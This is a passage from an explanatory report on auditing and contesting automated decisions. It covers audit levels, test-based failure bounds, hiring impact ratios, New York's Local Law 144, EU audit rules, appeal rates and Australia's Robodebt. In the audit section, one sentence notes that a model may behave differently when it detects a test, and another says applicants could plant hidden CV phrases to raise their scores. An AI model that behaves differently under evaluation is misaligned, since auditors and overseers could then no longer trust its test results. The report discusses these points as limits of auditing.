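The costs are rough estimates. When the paper appeared in January 2026, the third level looked very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so a reader who doesn't know the level of an audit learns little from the words "independently audited".

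Even the cheapest level of audit would add at least 10% to the cost of Nevada's $2.6 million appeals tool. One audit of the underlying model could serve every agency that uses it, but each agency would still have to test the model in its own work.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and the system passes them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3. The upper bound on p, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 3/n, which is 1 in 1,000 for this audit.

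After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000, so a system that makes 10 million decisions could still fail 10,000 times. The true number may be far lower, even zero. Lowering the upper bound to ten failures in 10 million decisions would take 3 million clean tests.

The calculation assumes above all that the tests resemble real use. If the auditor's CVs are neat and complete while real ones contain gaps, odd formats and foreign qualifications, the bound applies only to neat CVs. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The tests must be independent too, so 3,000 rewordings of one CV provide much less evidence than 3,000 different CVs.

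The auditor must also recognise a failure when it happens. If checkers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 20,000. An audit with a reassuring overall figure can still establish little about a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 CVs came from deaf applicants, the system could be failing almost 10 per cent of deaf applicants.

None of this covers people who search for the system's weak points. An applicant who discovers that a hidden phrase in a CV raises the score will use it every time, however rarely the phrase would appear by chance. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave. This is much of their argument for examining a system's internals.

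### What an impact ratio shows

Hiring audits mostly compare groups, usually by the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes as a group's selection rate relative to that of the group the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to look more closely. This tool would have to pass 40 per cent of women to reach 0.8 if it still passed 50 per cent of men.

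The ratio means little when few people apply. If ten women and ten men apply and the tool passes three women and five men, the ratio is again 0.6, but passing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. With a thousand women and a thousand men and the same pass rates, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

Even then, a low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination. The legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, as Burrows (2026) explains in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. She writes that the Trump administration is attacking the part of that law that deals with unequal outcomes, so a ratio of 0.6 is now probably less likely to lead to a federal investigation.

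A good ratio can also hide discrimination. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Pooling different jobs is one way this can happen. Say 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool passes 50 men and 30 women. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for office jobs, and it passes 30 men and 50 women. Overall it passes 80 men and 80 women, a ratio of 1.0, although the ratio within each job is 0.6.

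For tools that give scores, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, show in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the range. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if the women in the upper half score only just above the median, and the retailer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it may interview no women.

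### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to decide on hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must publish the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. It must also tell them how to request another selection process, but it can refuse the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative.

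The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, at least until someone brings a case under other discrimination law. The audit does not cover age, although the federal commission's first settlement in a discrimination case over hiring software, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants. The duties fall on employers, who mostly lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or how the software works internally.

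Employers also have great freedom to decide whether the law covers them. The law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, may have judged theirs to be out of scope, or may have commissioned an audit without publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, and the study's title refers to this condition.

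Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with worse results did not publish them. Employers have an incentive not to publish poor results, because the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a claimant win a much larger discrimination case.

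In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's information line with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department received two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), but because complaints rarely got through, this low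 number was not evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. Neither review examined the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

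The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools more. But Timko and Schmidt note that it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, look for unreported violations or pursue all 17 potential violations. *Null Compliance* had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller held that the law allows such investigations but that the department rarely attempts them.

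Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office in the department to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

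More staff and a complaints office could fix the misdirected calls and the shallow reviews. They would do less about employers who decide their tools are out of scope, because a rejected applicant seldom knows enough about the hiring process to dispute that decision.

### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of their compliance with the Act's duties. The companies must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Much of what the auditors examine is AI, such as the systems that recommend posts and remove content.

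The Act is also clearer about what happens after an audit. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or has comments, the company has one month to set out what it will do about each recommendation, or to justify doing something else. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential details. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

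The companies published their first audit reports in late 2024, and several contained negative conclusions about particular duties. A New York bias audit cannot reach a negative conclusion, because Local Law 144 sets no threshold that a tool must meet. The EU's Digital Services Act also leaves a gap. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and children, but does not say how much risk is too much. Auditors can more easily confirm that a company carried out an assessment than judge whether it reached the right answer.

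Article 40 gives researchers a separate way to get platform data, and they choose their own questions. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data safe. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides.

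The clearest results so far concern access to data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, the first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing access to public data. The Commission had opened that case two years earlier, which is a long wait for a researcher who wants to study an election or a recommendation system that the company keeps changing.

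### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The audited company chooses and pays its auditor both in New York and under the Digital Services Act. Critics say this invites lenient audits. Brundage and colleagues agree that the risk is significant and compare it to "rubber stamping" by financial auditors before the 2008 crisis. Fees that don't depend on the result solve at most part of the problem, because the auditor still hopes to be hired next year. Evaluators of advanced models face added pressure because a company that dislikes their findings can deny them access to its next model.

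Some of the best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

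Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry as possible sources of payment for AI audits. They recommend none of these yet because there is so little evidence. They do say that lead auditors should not own shares in the company they audit, and that at the third assurance level someone other than that company must pay. Other fields limit the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. Such limits would be hard to apply in AI because so few companies build advanced models and perhaps only a few hundred specialists assess them.

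Repeat checks are easier to introduce than a new system for paying auditors. In New York, a second review of 32 sets of published results found at least 17 possible problems, where only one had been known before. A regulator could recheck a random sample every year, which would give auditors a reason to be careful regardless of who pays them.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies also object that deep access could leak a model worth billions of dollars or help criminals get around its safeguards. When the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they take the danger of leaks seriously and describe several ways to reduce it.

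An auditor can run white-box tests through an interface while the parameters stay on the company's servers. In one version, the auditor writes the tests using a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs them on the real model and data. The interface needs careful design because some intermediate results would let an auditor work out the parameters. For more sensitive work, auditors can use a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities under similar arrangements. Contracts and professional penalties also deter auditors from leaking information. AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so their own employees may well be a bigger leak risk than auditors.

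Companies in other industries already share secrets under such conditions. Before a merger, a "clean team" may study a rival's confidential data if it stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues also describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure enclaves, protected areas inside a chip, so that neither had to reveal its material to the other. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

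Auditors can also request only the access their question requires. *OMB Memo Outlines Contractual Requirements to Ensure Compliance With Unbiased AI Principles* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Office of Management and Budget has told federal agencies to request documents about a language model before they buy it, but to avoid requiring vendors to hand over the model's parameters. That is reasonable for a routine purchase, because an agency with a copy of the parameters would have to guard them and might have nobody able to examine them. If a model helps decide benefits or medical care, the contract could give an independent auditor the right to inspect it, which would avoid both problems.

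## Notice, reasons and appeal for the person affected

An audit might show that a bank's lending model wrongly refuses many self-employed people, but it does not reopen anyone's application. Suppose an electrician applies online for a loan of €8,000, and the bank's system automatically refuses her because the model's estimate of her chance of repaying falls below a threshold. The model used an annual income of €27,000 because it counted only the money paid into her main account. She earns €31,000, including payments from one regular customer into another account. With that figure, the system would have approved the loan.

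For a bank to correct a mistaken refusal, the person affected has to learn of the refusal and the reasons for it, challenge it, get a fresh decision from someone with the authority to change the outcome, and receive a remedy. If any of these steps fails, the error goes uncorrected.

### From refusal to remedy

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the recommendations of a January 2024 workshop on AI in US government, attended by officials, technology companies, researchers, and lawyers representing people whose cases such systems had decided. The organisers call notice a prerequisite for any challenge. They say an agency should tell people, in terms they can understand and act on, when software has wholly or partly decided their case. It should also tell the public before it chooses to adopt such a system, while objections can still affect the design.

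The system therefore has to produce a notice whenever its output changes someone's position. This is easy for a refused loan but harder for a tool that flags benefit claims for checks, because a payment can stop without anyone having refused it. Similarly, a hiring tool that shows a manager the top 20 applicants never formally rejects the rest. Designers have to decide in advance which of these events require a notice.

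The electrician also needs reasons specific to her case. If the letter says only that she did not meet the lending criteria, she has nothing to dispute. A useful letter lists the data the model used, including the €27,000, states the rule the bank applied, and explains why the bank considers that rule sound. The bank can write such a letter only if it kept a record of the decision.

To lodge a challenge, the person affected needs a reasonable deadline, a channel she can use and a way to submit facts for which the model has no field. The Lawfare workshop's organisers give the example of disability benefits. If the law grants help that is a "medical necessity", the factors in the software must not become the only way to prove necessity. One participant, who has severe physical disabilities, described how difficult it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it adopted an automated process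 for assessing need. The system may also have to suspend a decision during the challenge. Suspension matters little when the decision concerns a new loan, but a claimant whose benefit stops can run out of rent money long before a hearing.

Someone then has to reconsider the case. The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision, enough time, and more information than the model had. A reviewer who sees only the score and the €27,000 will probably refuse the loan again. (Reviewers with all these advantages may still defer to the machine.)

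The remedy may be a new decision, a reversal or compensation. The correction also has to reach every place that holds the wrong figure. If the bank approves this loan by hand but leaves €27,000 in its records, the electrician's next application will fail for the same reason. Even if her appeal succeeds, the software will still count income the same way.

### Alfrink's framework

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws together proposals of this kind from research published between 2016 and 2021. Its framework sets out five features a system should have and six practices for the people who develop and run it. Here are the features, applied to the bank.

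| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | A second model, run by an outside body, also scores each application, and a person decides when the two disagree |
| Interactive control over decisions | A loan officer can correct the income figure or override the refusal |
| Explanations of the system's behaviour | The letter gives the data, the rule and the bank's justification for the rule |
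| Human review and intervention requests | The electrician, or an adviser acting for her, can put her case to an officer who is able to reverse it |
| Tools for scrutiny by outsiders | The bank publishes how the model was built and how its error rate compares with that of loan officers |

The practices follow the stages of the system's life. Before building it, the organisation works out whom it could harm and makes the ability to contest decisions a condition for accepting the finished product. During design, it lets affected people argue with developers about which data to use and how to represent a person's circumstances. Alfrink and colleagues call this an "agonistic" approach, meaning a continuing dispute between the two sides rather than a single consultation. The other practices are quality assurance during development, quality assurance after launch, training for the people who use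 the system, and oversight by third parties such as regulators and civil society groups.

Alfrink and colleagues built the framework from other researchers' recommendations and present it as a starting point for testing. It does not show how many wrong decisions any of the features would prevent. Some of the features also conflict in practice. For instance, a second scoring model would also need the electrician's financial data, and another organisation could then lose it.

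The Lawfare recommendations add two steps that an agency can check before launch. The first is to stress-test the appeal route with realistic cases, like the rest of the software. The second is to write the route into the purchasing contract, with a term that stops the supplier from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

### Why an explanation may not help

Many lenders could comply with a duty to explain by telling the electrician, "You would have qualified with €3,000 more income." Software generates this kind of statement, called a counterfactual explanation, by searching for a small change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. The method takes little computing power, works on almost any model and produces sentences that most people understand.

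The sentence explains how she could succeed next time, which researchers call recourse. Recourse assumes that the refusal was right. The sentence leaves out that the bank thinks she earns €27,000, so she could easily spend a year trying to earn more when she already earns enough.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that people need different information to contest a decision than to seek recourse. An applicant seeking recourse wants a better result from a future decision, so she needs to know about things she can change, such as savings. If she instead contests a past decision as discriminatory, she needs to know whether it depended on things like race or sex, which an explanation designed for recourse will leave out.

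There are also many true counterfactuals for any refusal. The electrician might have qualified with more income, a smaller loan or a longer trading history. The bank chooses which one to send, and has little incentive to choose one that exposes a mistake. If it had written "you would have qualified with an income of €30,000", she would have noticed the problem at once, but it might have mentioned her trading history instead. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant whose recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong, and conclude that the lender should show applicants the data and ask them to confirm it.

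Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a counterfactual, even combined with a sound intuition that similar applicants should get the same answer, establishes only that there is an error in the applicant's case or one close to it. Suppose the electrician objects that two people who differ by only €3,000 should get the same answer. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the imaginary applicant with €30,000, in which case it was correct to refuse her. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence about her case.

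They reach a similar result for LIME, a popular method that estimates which inputs pushed a score up or down. If LIME showed that asking for a larger loan improved her chances, she would have reason to be suspicious. But the finding would show only that the model's probability estimates are inaccurate for some applicants like her, not that any of them received the wrong decision.

Huang and Grote are a little more optimistic, partly because they look only for information that justifies a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that justifies overturning the decision. Huang and Grote also think one kind of counterfactual is powerful on its own. A rejected job applicant has good grounds for a challenge if he can show that the tool would have selected him had he been white and everything else been the same. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside and consider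 only whether the decision maker applied its own standards correctly.

However, checking for discrimination can require many counterfactuals. A tool might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three protected characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

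Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence that the applicant's data is incorrect. If the electrician proves that she earns €31,000 and the model approves an applicant with that income, the bank can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. She therefore needs to see her data and rerun the model with corrected values.

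Another kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed two-year contract with a housing association. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But a real bank has no model trained on such contracts, so the electrician has to argue that this one matters, and a person has to judge how much.

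The remaining kind comes from comparing models. If a bank retrains its model with different but equally reasonable technical choices, the new model will be about as accurate overall but will give some applicants a different decision. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the electrician while 40 approve her. If she should be approved, 60 models are wrong, and if she should be refused, 40 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. In general, if a share *a* of the models approve, the chance of error is at least the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

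This is a strong reason to have a person look at the case, but not quite proof that the refusal was wrong. The 40 per cent describes the process of picking a model. If refusal was correct, the bank happened to pick a model that got it right. Agreement among models does not guarantee a correct decision either, since 100 models trained on the same faulty records can all make the same mistake.

Both papers favour letting applicants test the model on inputs of their own choosing. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because with enough answers someone could copy the model or infer other people's data. They also want case workers to help, since most people don't know which questions to ask. They mention Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected because of his personality test results. He knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it mattered to the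 test. Case workers cost money, and applicants who learn how a model works can game it, which well-off people are usually better placed to do. The arguments are theoretical, and neither paper tests whether people with this access win more appeals. The electrician, at least, would need only a copy of her data.

### What the law provides

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.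 Article 22 does not specify who hears the challenge, how soon, or what the person has to prove.

The word "solely" excludes many cases. If a loan officer had genuinely weighed the electrician's score against other information, Article 22 would not apply. It was also unclear whether the article applied when one company calculated a score and another used it. The scoring company could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how the score worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that the court held a credit score to be an automated decision in itself if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

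The CJEU's later judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned how much the scoring company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she needed much more: her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answers. The Vienna court had some reason for caution, because the score disclosed to her suggested good credit.

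The CJEU did not require the company to hand over everything on this list. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. The judges considered a bare formula too hard to understand. If the company claims a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which balances the interests. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

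The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. That comes close to accepting a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues argue would rarely support a successful challenge. They argue that the GDPR already entitles people to test the model with other inputs and to learn whether equally good models give different results, a broader reading than the CJEU has adopted.

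Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions that affect them, including decisions in which a human takes part. The right covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system, and it applies to most stand-alone systems of this kind. The affected person must believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Any right to have the decision reconsidered must come from other law. Article 86 also depends on the Act's high-risk rules, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

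The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by automated means, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", so organisations should not be able to avoid them just by having an employee click "approve".

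From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to let people opt out. In many cases, businesses can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, knows how to interpret the system's output and considers what the person submits. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people see the data behind such a decision and have the decision re-evaluated if the data were wrong. Neither law covers government agencies, but the US Constitution's guarantee of due process often requires agencies to give notice and a chance to object, as the Lawfare workshop's organisers point out.

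### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 50,000 people. If 80 per cent of them learn of the refusal, 40,000 can appeal. If 10 per cent of those people appeal, the agency receives 4,000 appeals, and if 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, it corrects 3,200 decisions. That is 6.4 per cent of the errors.

Better notices and better reviewers would help less than getting more people to appeal. If everyone learned of the refusal, the agency would correct 4,000 errors. If every appeal also succeeded, it would correct 5,000, or 10 per cent of all errors, because nine out of ten people still would not appeal. If instead the share of people who appeal doubled to 20 per cent and nothing else changed, the agency would correct 6,400.

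Figures on appeals are available for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older and disabled Americans choose in place of the traditional public programme. The plans often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment. Insurers increasingly use AI to review these requests, but the figures cover all denials, whether software or staff made them. The table draws on two analyses by the health policy organisation KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The nursing figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

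| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All insurers, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly | About 9% |
| Admission to skilled nursing facilities, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | About 17% |
| Standard requests, six largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% | Unknown |

The 2025 figures are the newest, but they cover fewer insurers and exclude urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent may not reflect a change in practice. They also omit the share of denials that people appealed, which is needed to work out how many denials were reversed on appeal.

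A contractor called naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests for skilled nursing. It denied 14 per cent of them, and insurers overturned 97 per cent of its denials on appeal. Patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over a naviHealth algorithm that predicts how long someone will need care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the inspector general's figures do not show how many denials it influenced.

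### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People, or their doctors, are more likely to appeal a denial when the case is strong, so the appeals in the 2024 figures are not a random sample of denials. Many people also send documents that were missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it had. And an insurer may give in because fighting an appeal costs more than paying. For these reasons, the figures don't show that insurers were wrong about four denials in five.

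To estimate the error rate, someone has to examine denials whether or not anyone appealed. The HHS inspector general did this with a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, and found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*).

Applying the two rates to 1,000 denials allows a comparison, though it combines data from different years. At the 2019 error rate, 130 of the denials would be wrong. At the 2024 rates, people would appeal 115 and insurers would overturn 93 of those. The published totals are consistent with all 93 being among the 130 wrong denials, which would leave 37 errors uncorrected. They are also consistent with most of the 93 appeals succeeding because of new documents, which would leave nearly all of the 130 errors uncorrected.

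The overturn rate also varies widely between services. Henry reports in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the American Medical Association, that insurers overturned 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation. About a third of patients appealed. The 95 per cent rate for skilled nursing strongly suggests that something is wrong with the first review, though it does not show how many unappealed denials were mistaken.

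### Delay and unequal access

Appeals can slow a service down. A bank that decides in seconds has to employ people who spend hours on each challenge, including hopeless ones. The bank can limit this work by letting applicants check their data before it decides, so that it can correct errors like the electrician's by running the model again and reserve its reviewers for disputes that need judgement. A wrong refusal often causes the delay that matters most. A patient wrongly refused rehabilitation after a brain injury may recover less well because of the wait, and winning an appeal three weeks later cannot fully repair that harm.

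A more serious objection is that appeals favour people who are confident, articulate and well. In June 2024 insurers denied 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of those from everyone else. Many of these residents would struggle to contest a denial without help. Medicare patients have doctors who can appeal for them, but benefit claimants and rejected job applicants usually have nobody to do so, and may well appeal less often as a result.

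Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that appeals shift the burden onto individuals. They suggest letting people talk directly to the decision maker, allowing others to represent them, and helping those with the same problem to find each other and act together. The effort people will make to appeal varies. In 2024 the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser, an insurer that generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9 per cent at CVS, though KFF's figures do not show why.

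Automatic review removes some of the burden of appealing. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial after an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to do anything more. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace lack this automatic step. In 2025 Medicaid plans overturned 47 per cent of appealed denials and marketplace plans 43 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. The programmes also differ in their patients and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive. The automatic step still helps only patients who appeal in the first place.

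Reviewing a random sample of refusals can uncover errors whether or not anyone appeals. Suppose the benefits agency refused 200,000 people, including the 50,000 wrongly refused. If it re-examines 2,000 refusals chosen at random, it should find about 500 errors and can estimate the error rate at 25 per cent, give or take two points. It would correct far fewer cases than the 3,200 corrected on appeal, but the sample would include people who never complain, and the errors would help it identify common causes. A sample of 250 was enough for the inspector general to identify two such causes. Insurers were applying clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, and they were asking for more documents when the existing medical records were sufficient.

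Sampling cannot replace appeals, because some errors don't show in the file. A reviewer who sampled the electrician's application would see an income of €27,000, bank statements that matched it and the bank's rule correctly applied. Unless the reviewer contacted her, they would not find out about the second account.

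## Turning complaints into changes to the system

Suppose the electrician wins her appeal, and over the next year 200 other self-employed applicants win theirs for the same reason. Each gets a loan. But the bank's software still counts only the income paid into an applicant's main account, so it keeps refusing people like them, most of whom never appeal. The officers who hear the appeals can't change the software, and the team responsible for it may never learn of the problem because the bank treats each appeal as a closed case.

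Tran calls the missing link "authoritative corrigibility", meaning an institution's capacity to connect a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change what it does. Someone has to record the evidence and get it to a body responsible for the system. That body has to give a reasoned answer that others can review, and it needs the practical power to carry out its decision. An advisory panel is not enough if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. An institution can meet the standard and still keep its system, as long as it documents its reasons and the decision stays open to revision. A change doesn't prove that the link works, since a bank might drop a model only because the licence fee went up. Tran therefore looks for records that trace a particular concern to a response by an identified decision-maker.

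Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented case of complaints failing to change a system. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, rather than machine learning, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australians who receive benefits while working part-time or casually report their earnings every fortnight, because the benefit for each fortnight depends on the income in that fortnight. The tax office has employers' figures, but these are totals for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 the government divided each total evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. (Two departments ran the scheme, and "the department" here covers both. All Robodebt amounts are in Australian dollars.)

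For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or $26,000 in total, and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, even though she owes nothing.

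The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later Royal Commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits have earnings that vary. The method is especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Before 2015, the department matched tax data only to find cases worth checking. A compliance officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt removed this step, as Kyrou (2024) describes in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The department instead told recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves, usually online. If they did not reply, or the department found the reply unsatisfactory, it raised a debt and added a 10 per cent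 "recovery fee", assuming the recipient was at fault. The woman in the example would owe $6,435. The department could deduct the money from her benefits, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

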